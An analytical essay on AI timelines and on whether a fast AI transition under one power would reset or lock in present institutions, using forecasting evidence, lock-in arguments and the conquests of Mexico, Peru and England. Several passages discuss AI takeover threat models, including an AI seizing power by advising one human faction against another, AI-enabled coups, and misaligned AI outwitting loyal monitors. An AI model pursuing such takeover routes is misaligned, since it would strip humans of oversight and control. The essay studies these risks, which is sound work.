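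Completing half of tasks that take two to four hours is a much weaker result than completing half of those that take 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence at a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's central estimates for real work are roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of the gap may arise because staff give AI tasks that are impossible or badly described, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, forecasts look far too optimistic if they treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over to AI.

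AI may already be speeding up AI development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

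This estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers. The redactions weaken the case for the estimate, but they are also evidence that a leading company is keeping its ideas from competitors, as Kokotajlo's repaired argument requires.

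### How close the competitors were

In late 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on some of Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Public models may understate the gap between companies, though, because a lead would appear first in models that a company keeps for internal use.

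The gap between countries is wider, at least in computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and forecasts that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies chip numbers by performance and finds that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

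China's own chips are only part of what its companies use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies had remote access to foreign computing power equal to about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This helps to explain how a country with so few chips stayed within months of the frontier, a position that depends heavily on access the United States has begun to cut off. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the gap in ability grows from between 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold to nearly sixfold.

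The United States' lead in these figures matters most in a software explosion, where existing chips decide the outcome. In a full-stack explosion, the ability to build power stations and factories quickly would matter more. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. A slower transition might therefore reduce the United States' lead as well as the concentration of power.

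Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, but both are subject to the US government. If the government took control of both companies, whether anyone could resist it would depend on how close China was to the US in AI capability.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters read the same evidence from November 2026 very differently. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, moved its dates forward within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

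Their biggest reason is METR's finding. They attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI and add that to the normal rate of 1, which gives a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall rate were only 1.3 times the historical one, and the same 80% share would then give an AI speed-up of about 1.2.

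Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right about the date and the theft, the transition could be fast without leaving the United States as the sole leader.

Naam thinks the AI Futures forecasts are badly wrong, because AI performs far worse on real work than on benchmarks and has improved more slowly there. But most of his evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic has published much less. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. If it is, his figures would understate the leading company's speed, and the race would be less close than it looks.

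Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these two. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but his expectation of an intelligence explosion afterwards has risen less. The roughly twofold speed-up so far suggests that extra research labour helps even without a matching increase in chips, which counts against the strongest claims that chips are a bottleneck. Chips could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

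Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much too conservative to her (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because its tests had too few long tasks.

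Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead is a 3.2-fold gap, and the speed-up would widen it to between 10-fold and 32-fold. However, the 3.6 months may already include some of the speed-up.

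## Does a fast transition under one power reset the present or lock it in?

A fast transition under one power can reset some present arrangements and lock in others. The winner can ignore the laws, contracts and promises that other people used to enforce, but it may also make some present arrangements permanent, starting with its own. The arrangements it brings into power may last longer after a fast transition than after a slow one, because nobody has time to revise them. The common view, that there will be a reset, is probably right about most of what outsiders have built, but it leaves out the winner's own arrangements.

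### Why speed might preserve things

Suppose an AI company trains its models on a document about how they should behave. The staff know the document is vague about who may give orders in an emergency, and they plan to fix it next year. In the autumn the company's AI starts to improve itself, and by spring no government can overrule the company. The AI that enforces the company's decisions was trained on the vague version. If the transition had taken twenty years, the company, its critics and several governments would probably have rewritten the document many times.

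The risk that a rule will be revised adds up over the years, as the risks to a cage-free pledge do. A rule with a 5% chance of being replaced each year has a 36% chance of surviving a twenty-year transition. But a short transition helps the rule last only if something makes it hard to change afterward.

Speed also gives a winner a reason to make its institutions hard to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out in *AGI and Lock-in* that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and new technology, and that AI that thinks faster than people would accelerate both. If such events came a hundred times as often, a ruler would live through a century's worth of turmoil every year. People in charge might need far more stable institutions than today's just to stay safe and in office for a normal lifetime. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on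 their AI systems, making those institutions even more stable might take few extra resources.

### How AGI could keep a goal in force

Many past rulers hoped to last, and almost none did. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues trace the instability of past governments to foreign interference, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI, which they assume can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove all of these causes.

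The argument starts with how an institution could preserve its goal as information. Writing preserves very little of what people think. For example, nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. An AI could spend years discussing unusual cases with an institution's founders, and the institution could store the AI's entire mind and consult it later. The institution's goal could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or revering a particular religion.

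Extra copies protect the stored mind from decay. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others. If a computer keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by doing each part several times. A calculation that would otherwise take *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is feasible even for enormous calculations. A meteor would destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also need copies in many parts of the world.

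Acting on the goal is harder than storing it, because a mind's values can change as it learns, even if its storage is perfect. An AI that has spent a year on an engineering project might no longer want what it wanted at the start. The institution could frequently reset such systems to a thoroughly tested earlier state and have less experienced copies check their work. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

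All of this requires alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only a relatively easy version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. Its founders might accept an AI that shared most of their values if the alternative was leaving everything to their descendants.

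Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it. The argument assumes it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters pose little threat. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, but AI systems don't need food and could run on nuclear power. Rebels would face loyal AI systems that far outnumber people.

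Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which an AI constantly watches each person. In 2022, renting eight AI chips, which together had perhaps as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year, and AGI would probably make the world much richer too. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need nearly this much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from settling space without permission.

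They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the original goal, because nobody can list every possible cause of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society that didn't mind stagnating could avoid most reasons to change. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

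Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is possible, not that anyone will build it, and they accept that almost nobody may want one that its founders could never change. Their argument doesn't depend on a fast transition, since a large majority of the world's powers could agree to set up the institution after decades of talks. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of entering a permanent state adds up to 63% over a thousand years. Speed may therefore have less effect on whether lock-in ever happens than on what gets locked in. Arrangements that exist today are more likely to become permanent after a fast transition than after a slow one, when lock-in might preserve arrangements that nobody has thought of yet.

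### How ten years of power could become permanent

MacAskill starts from the same argument, in which a dominant country, company or alliance writes a constitution, trains an AI to enforce it and builds police and military robots that obey it. He then adds several ways the winner's values could last even without a constitution.

Rulers might stop dying, either because medicine ends ageing or because they can copy their minds into computers. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. Most new minds will probably be AIs, whose goals are chosen by their makers, and a dictator would not need to spy on subjects designed to agree with him. A free society might accidentally make its values permanent in the same way. If moral progress comes partly from new generations who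 disagree with their parents, it could stop once parents can choose their children's moral views.

People may also be able to alter their own beliefs and desires much more precisely than they can now. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, or give himself a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire. This would matter most if the zealot also held power indefinitely.

A single global power would also face less disruption, because it would have no foreign competitors. It might eventually run out of major technologies to discover, and then inventions would stop upsetting the social order.

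A winner would not need all of these methods from the start. Each period of secure power could give a ruler time to arrange a longer one, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government that is very likely to last 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

Whether this leads to permanent power depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. If the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in every period of about 1,000 years, they have a 35% chance of keeping it for ten periods and will eventually lose it. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if rulers become safer faster than new dangers appear. No government in history has achieved this, but AI that keeps getting better at forecasting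 and policing might make it possible.

MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process. The framers of the US Constitution wrote down liberal values that have survived, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, an 18th-century investment in governance could shape the very distant future. The common view predicts the opposite for a fast transition under one power.

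MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. A one-in-three chance of an event that settles everything would produce this fall, but so would events certain to settle about a third of what is now uncertain, so the figure should not be read as the probability of lock-in. The estimate is a personal judgement that also covers futures in which several powers divide up space, so it is weak evidence of what a single fast winner would do. It rests partly on MacAskill's view, reported in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that there is more than a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years.

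### Whose arrangements last?

A fast transition under one power can reset some arrangements and lock in others. An arrangement may become permanent if it is part of how the winner makes decisions or serves something the winner wants. It loses its force if it worked only because other people could punish the winner for ignoring it. For instance, the donor's testing law would outlast a company's victory only if the company liked the law.

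What survives therefore depends on who wins:

| Winner | More likely to last | More likely to lose its force |
|---|---|---|
| A company | The authority of its chief executive or board, and the rules its AI learned | Regulation, and the rights of people outside the company |
| An elected government | Its constitution, at least on paper, and the privileges of its citizens | Other countries' sovereignty, and treaties that restrain the winner |
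| A small group that seizes power | Its members' values and loyalties, and the parts of the state they find useful | Elections and independent courts |
| An AI with goals nobody chose | Whatever values and habits its training left behind | Human property, law and public office |

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first project to build AGI ends up governing the world. If that project is a company, its AI would probably answer either to the chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. In the second case, ordinary rules about shares and board seats would in effect become the world's constitution, though nobody designed or tested them for that purpose. Those rules might not last long, because a chief executive with a superintelligent AI could outwit the board or ignore it.

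A company is also the least likely of these projects to get that far. Its government starts with far more hard power and can watch the company and take it over. The resulting state project would be hasty and would probably not include other countries. The company's shareholders would lose control, and the rules that lasted might be whatever officials could put together in a few weeks.

Investments in laws seem most likely to last if the winning power is an elected government. But its institutions could survive without doing their job, and then those investments wouldn't really have lasted. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in a podcast episode presented by Qureshi that elections might continue but stop mattering. Checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and an official with a vast AI workforce might be able to get around them.

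Some democratic rules would also be risky to keep unchanged, so even a winner that wants to preserve democracy has to decide which part of it to preserve. If countries shared control of an AGI project on the basis of one person, one vote, any of them could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes instead, but that could become unfair as populations change. Suppose one country has 300 million people and three votes, and another has 100 million people and one vote. If the smaller country grows to a billion people, each of its citizens has a tenth as much voting power as a citizen of the other.

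In an AI-enabled coup, a small group uses AI systems to seize power. If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, the group would need little help from other people to take or keep power, so a coup may be the most direct route from a fast transition to lock-in. The group could discard some existing institutions, such as the constitution, and keep others, such as the tax office.

The values that lasted would be those of people willing to seize power. MacAskill expects such people to be more prone than average to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, raises the same concern but adds that rulers who already have everything may have less practical reason to mistreat anyone. The plotters also take a large risk, because they must give their AI systems enough power to overthrow a state. If those systems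 have goals that differ from the plotters', the plotters may be helping the AI take power.

An AI with goals nobody chose would presumably have no use for human institutions, but some traces of the present might survive. According to the same Forethought note, the AI's goals would probably be mostly recognisable to people, since they would come from training that people designed. Companies train their models to be kind and honest, and some of that might carry over. Models also spend much of their training on automated tasks, which could instil a drive to finish on time or to use resources well. An AI with mainly those drives might preserve very little of the present beyond a concern for deadlines and efficiency.

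### How permanent would it be?

Lock-in can often end a present investment without being permanent. If the winner discards the donor's testing law and relents fifty years later, that is too late to help the law. Doubts that lock-in could last a million years therefore give little reason to expect discarded investments to survive. Those doubts matter more for the arrangements the winner keeps.

The power that wins a fast transition may later change its values. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that immortality leads to stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep altering it and it tends to decay. These comparisons are only partly convincing, because a firm can't restore its founders from a backup to settle a dispute, and a power with advanced AI might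 be able to.

Backups only help a ruler who wants to be bound by them, though, and someone with secure power may see little reason to give up the freedom to choose differently later. MacAskill agrees that a dictator might reconsider or give power away. But moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator could avoid hearing any opposing argument. The arrangements a winner keeps are therefore more likely to last if it never has to defend them.

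The winner might also choose to share power. Forethought notes that a winning project could publish its models or hand them over to political leaders. It favours a temporary arrangement with a fixed end date, like the one used to found the satellite organisation Intelsat, so that permanent institutions can be designed later with AI's help. Another Forethought essay calls the aim "viatopia", a society on track for a very good future that hasn't yet decided what that future is. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accordingly recommends preventing autocracy after AGI and delaying events that could force the world onto one path.

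Keeping options open still requires an authority that can stop everyone else from closing them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to protect a period of reflection could also end it and impose its own values. This danger seems greatest after a fast transition, when the temporary authority would be new and no one outside it could make it give up power on schedule.

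Other people might overthrow the winner, most plausibly before its position is secure. Foreign governments could demand a copy of the AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. For the period after that, Finnveden and colleagues worry most about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage in a centralised one. Loyal AI guards might also fail to understand what a more capable, disloyal AI was doing, so the winner would have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban anything more capable. Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, which would keep the winner's control from lasting forever but is too far off to affect plans for this century.

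Even a loyal and secure institution may have unclear goals. An AI told to preserve democracy would have to decide whether digital people can vote, which its founders may never have considered. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving many copies of the original AI the same evidence in different orders. If the order changes their verdicts, the goal doesn't settle the question. The institution could then choose a mediocre but safe option or avoid the subject. An institution that feared drift enough could even halt philosophy and technology, but a society that stopped too early might not leave Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable.

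An unclear goal may therefore lead to stagnation instead of change, and it also gives power to whoever interprets it. Forethought thinks the most obvious approach is to give a project's governing board the final say wherever the AI's constitution is unclear. In the company with the vague document, the board would then decide who may give orders in an emergency, and its decision could become permanent.

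## What survived when small forces conquered large states quickly?

When small forces conquered Mexico, Peru and England, the top rulers fell within a few years and most of the old elite eventually lost its land or its power. Local government, labour duties and many everyday customs lasted for generations. The conquerors kept much of this because they needed local workers and officials, but a power with enough AI labour might not.

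### Three conquests as precedents

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined, contrary to what many people assume.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had up to 200,000 people, and its empire had several million. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, but a revolt drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and captured the city.

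Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. Spain didn't control the whole region until 1572.

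In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the harbours that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, rather than conquer empires. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers to carry out the plan. Kokotajlo dates its completion to 1513. That date is early, since Afonso failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

Better technology helped the Europeans win, but Kokotajlo doubts it was enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the Europeans also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Aztec and Inca rulers had never dealt with such invaders. An AI might therefore need only a moderate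 advantage of each kind, and it might win by advising one human faction against another.

### Disease, allies and the choice of cases

The main objection is that disease was mostly responsible for these conquests. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, argued that smallpox and other Old World infections had destroyed American societies' ability to resist. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that he exploited.

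Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He added that in Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had controlled the capital and lost it, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease had cut Aztec strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. Barnett objected that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command, in which case the number of survivors is a poor measure of its strength.

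Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Before reading one of them, he published several predictions, including one, with 80% confidence, that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. He later judged this prediction correct. This is a weak test, because he judged the prediction himself and disease could still have decided the outcome if Cortés's chance without it was only a little over 10%.

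Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for the idea of a small force conquering a large state, because Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army by the final siege. *Trauma and Transition in Sixteenth Century Central Mexico* (Berdan, 1993) treats these alliances as a more effective weapon than Spanish steel or firearms. The Aztec empire was a loose collection of conquered states, and many of them wanted to stop paying tribute. According to *From Conquest to Centralization* (Garfias and Sellars), it was far from clear when the allies joined that Spain would end up ruling them. The closest parallel might be an AI that joins a large human coalition as its smallest member and ends up in charge of it.

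Kokotajlo also considered whether he had picked unusual cases. He answered that three such conquerors from one small region and one short period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that there were few failures. In reply, Dominik Lukeš pointed out that the Spanish had much less success against the Maya, whose states were more fragmented, and that the Portuguese achieved little in China or Japan. Lukeš also argued that Cortés and Pizarro toppled new and unpopular empires with local help but had far less control than Germany had over occupied Poland.

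In comparing these conquests with AI, Kokotajlo considered a people to have lost once they had no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst effects took another century to arrive. But that century matters a great deal to someone asking which investments last.

### What remained of central Mexico's institutions

The basic political unit of central Mexico was the *altepetl*, a city-state with its own territory, ruler, temple and market. The Aztec empire collected tribute from 371 of them, grouped into 38 provinces, and usually left their rulers in place as long as they paid. When Spain took the empire's place, it left regional organisation practically intact and laid its own administration over the city-states, according to Horn's *Coyoacan*.

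The first layer of that administration was the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a Spanish settler to labour and tribute from a native community. Berdan's account covers roughly the first hundred years of Spanish rule:

| Arrangement | In the first decades | By about 1620 |
|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire | Spain replaced it as overlord. | It was gone. |
| City-states | They became the basis for encomiendas, parishes and, from the 1530s, town councils. | They were still the main units of local politics. |
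| Local rulers | Many stayed on, often as governors for life. | Elected governors had taken over much of their power. |
| Nobles | Many kept their titles, land and dependent workers. | They had lost much of all three. |
| Commoners' labour and tribute | They owed it through the same local channels. | They still owed it, increasingly to Spaniards. |
| Land | Most stayed in native hands. | Most of it in the valleys of Mexico and Puebla belonged to Spaniards. |
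| Religion | The Spanish quickly suppressed the state cult and human sacrifice. | Public worship was Christian, but many older beliefs continued. |

The new town councils looked Spanish but worked differently. Lockhart's *Postconquest Nahua Society and Concepts Viewed Through Nahuatl Writings* draws on documents that the Nahuas, the main people of central Mexico, wrote in their own language. A Spanish city had two *alcaldes*, or judges, who served the whole city, while a Nahua alcalde mainly represented his own district. Nahua towns either rotated the office among the districts in the traditional order or added alcaldes until every major district had one. Lockhart thinks the Spanish were only partly aware of these differences.

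The arrangement for settling disputes between neighbours survived the fall of the empire. In 1584, more than sixty years after the conquest, a commoner called Simón complained to one of these councils in the town of Tulancingo. His neighbour Cristóbal had killed one of his turkeys, and when Simón went to demand it back, Cristóbal knocked him down with a digging stick. The accuser, the accused and the judges were all native, and Simón's petition opened in the style of pre-conquest oratory. The conquest had changed their tools and money, though. The digging stick had an iron tip, the knife Cristóbal called for was steel, and Simón counted his wife's medical costs in pesos.

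The councils also took over the old rulers' job of drafting labour. They assigned workers to the local Spanish grant-holder and sometimes argued that his demands were too high. Spain therefore had a working system of tribute, which the towns could officially resist through the same councils.

Religion changed more at the top than in the villages. Patron saints replaced the gods who had protected each city-state and district, and people often treated the saints as they had treated the gods. When a woman named Ana asked her town council for a building plot, she served the councillors food and drink and promised incense to San Miguel, because the land was his. The historian Jennifer Scheper Hughes argues that native Catholics spent a century turning an imposed religion into one they recognised as sacred, and that the colonial church had to give way (described in UC Riverside, 2021).

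These institutions survived even as the population they served collapsed. Estimates of central Mexico's population in 1519 range from about 14 million to 25 million, and by 1605 little more than a million native people may have been left.

### Tlaxcala's bargain

Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered, was Cortés's most important ally. Kokotajlo writes in his essay that Spain betrayed its allies and broke its treaties by taking control of the whole region. He is right about sovereignty, since Tlaxcala became part of the Spanish empire like everywhere else, but it did get something in return.

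Tlaxcalan embassies went to Spain, and in 1535 the Crown gave the city a coat of arms, the title "Very Loyal" and a guarantee that it would stay directly under the king. Its four rulers became permanent members of the town council. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes how, around 1552, the council commissioned a huge painting of the alliance with Cortés to support its case for further privileges. The Tlaxcalans were still making that case centuries later. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* includes a collection of their royal privileges with documents dated from 1732 to 1808.

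The bargain therefore lasted for almost all of Spanish rule, but as a set of royal favours rather than a treaty between powers. Tlaxcala had no army that could make Spain keep its word, so it relied on a Crown that wanted loyal subjects, a legal system that accepted petitions, and a council that kept sending them. This is modest encouragement for anyone who hopes to win a future ruler's gratitude now.

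The privileges didn't protect Tlaxcala's nobles from change at home. By 1553 they were complaining that commoners had grown rich from cochineal, a red dye made from insects, and no longer respected their lords.

### Labour in Peru and trade in the Portuguese ports

The Inca state made households take turns working on its roads, fields and buildings, a duty called the *mit'a*. In the 1570s the Spanish viceroy Francisco de Toledo reorganised it to supply workers for the silver mines at Potosí. Highland communities had to send about a seventh of their adult men each year, and native lords had to make sure they went. The draft lasted until 1812, more than twice as long as the Inca empire had.

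The mit'a continued to supply a state with labour after the conquest, as the Inca rulers had intended, but villagers lost what they had received in return. The Incas had fed their workers and stored grain for bad years. Spain used the same labour duty to send men to dangerous mines for the benefit of a distant king. Someone who invests in an institution for the good it does can therefore lose the whole investment even if a conqueror keeps the institution running.

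The Portuguese wanted to tax and redirect existing trade in the Indian Ocean, so they had good reason to keep it going. They sold passes to merchant ships and seized ships that sailed without one. At Hormuz they kept the local king as a vassal who paid them tribute, but the sultan of Malacca lost his city to them in 1511. In Goa, which Afonso de Albuquerque took in 1510, they left village communities in charge of their own land. In 1526 they recorded the villages' customs in a charter, partly to settle what taxes the villages owed.

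The Portuguese tolerated Hindu temples in Goa at first but began destroying them around 1540. The villages, however, went on managing their fields and paying their taxes.

### England after 1066

The Norman conquest of England is a useful comparison because there was no epidemic and both sides had similar technology and the same religion. William of Normandy invaded in 1066 with perhaps 7,000 men. In 1086 his officials compiled Domesday Book, which lists who held land in most of England before the conquest and who held it that year.

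*Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086* (Baxter and Lewis) calls the Norman Conquest the "most comprehensive elite takeover in England's recorded history". By a common estimate, English landholders had only about 5% of the land south of the River Tees by 1086. The exact share is uncertain because Domesday names thousands of landholders and historians can't always tell which entries refer to the same person, but the loss was clearly large. *What Does the Domesday Book Tell Us About the Norman Conquest?* (Bulman 2025) says the Normans systematically stripped the old aristocracy of its landed wealth.

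The institutions of government survived much better. England kept its shires and their subdivisions, the hundreds, and the courts of both went on meeting. William's commissioners relied on this system to compile Domesday Book, taking sworn evidence from local juries shire by shire. The king still collected the old land tax and issued silver pennies from the same mints, mostly through moneyers with English names. The office of sheriff also survived, but Normans replaced most of the English sheriffs.

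English lords lost nearly everything in twenty years, while many Mexican nobles kept their positions for decades. One likely reason is that William had thousands of followers who expected land and could do an English lord's job of providing soldiers and keeping order, whereas early Spanish settlers in Mexico were few and didn't speak the language. If this is right, elites last as long as the conqueror has nobody to replace them.

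### Did institutions survive because the conquerors needed them?

The cases fit a pattern in which conquerors took the highest offices and the richest property and kept the local institutions that brought in taxes and labour. But local institutions might also have survived because people refused to give them up, or because a few thousand settlers hadn't got round to changing them.

Garfias and Sellars provide some of the best evidence that a ruler's need for intermediaries affects whether they last. They studied how the Spanish Crown replaced encomienda holders with its own salaried officials. The Crown disliked these grant-holders, who kept much of the revenue and had their own militias, but it relied on them to put down revolts. García Martínez (2011), in *Encomenderos españoles y British residents*, compares them to the officials through whom Britain later supervised native rulers.

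Garfias and Sellars found that the Crown took direct control sooner where the native population fell faster. With fewer people, there was less danger of revolt, so the Crown had less need of the grant-holders. The grants also yielded less tribute and labour, so their holders had less reason to defend them. In Yucatán, where the population stayed relatively dense, the encomienda lasted well into the 18th century.

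The link might run the other way, if harsh grant-holders caused more deaths. Garfias and Sellars therefore used tree rings to identify severe droughts followed by unusually wet years, a sequence that tended to bring outbreaks of the deadly disease *cocoliztli*. Spanish administration could hardly have caused the weather, and the districts it hit also moved to direct rule faster. The grant-holders were Spaniards, so this is only indirect evidence about native institutions. But it does show a ruler discarding intermediaries who had been useful once they were no longer worth keeping.

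Native communities also did better if they had something the Spanish wanted but couldn't take. *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears* (Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha, 2022) follows 1,093 Mexican settlements from 1548 to 1790. Their average population fell from 2,377 to 128 by 1646, and 36% of them had disappeared by 1790, though 13% ended up larger than they began. It then compares places that had paid tribute in four different goods before the conquest.

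- **Cochineal** sold very well in Europe. Growing it took skill and close attention, so outsiders struggled to copy the process or run it with forced labour. Compared with similar settlements, those that produced it were about a fifth as likely to disappear in any given year, and their populations were 1.7 times greater at the end of the colonial period.
- **Cacao and gold** were also in demand, but planters could grow cacao in other colonies and the Spanish could seize gold mines. These settlements lasted about twice as long as similar ones but ended up no larger.
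- **Quetzal feathers** had been precious to Aztec nobles, and Europeans had little use for them. Settlements that supplied them vanished from the records much earlier than similar places, and their average populations were more than 86% smaller by 1790.

Only 74 of the settlements were cochineal towns, and they may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't measure. But the results held when the study compared places with similar climates, disease risks and market access. They suggest that a community was safer if the conqueror needed its willing cooperation, and that having something useful, such as a mine, wasn't enough because the conqueror could take it over.

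Some customs lasted even though the Spanish didn't need them, largely because no one in power cared about them. The Spanish gained nothing from the way Nahua families arranged their houses around a courtyard, passed on property or greeted their elders. Lockhart's work on Nahuatl supports this. The language hardly changed until the 1540s, borrowed mainly Spanish nouns for the next century, and took on Spanish verbs and grammar only after about 1640, when many more Nahuas lived and worked alongside Spaniards.

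Spanish indifference protected valuable things, such as land, less well. Disease left so much land empty that for decades few Spaniards challenged the towns' claims to theirs. By the late 17th century land was scarce again, and officials demanded proof of ownership. Many towns had no proper title and had to write down their legends as evidence, including one about a leader who turned into a feathered serpent.

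### What if the conqueror doesn't need workers?

The main limit of these precedents as a guide to AI is that Cortés's successors couldn't farm Mexico, collect its taxes or judge its petty thefts by themselves, so they had to keep the people and institutions that could. A power with AI systems to do this work would have much less reason to keep them. It might remove town councils as William removed English lords, because it would have plenty of replacements.

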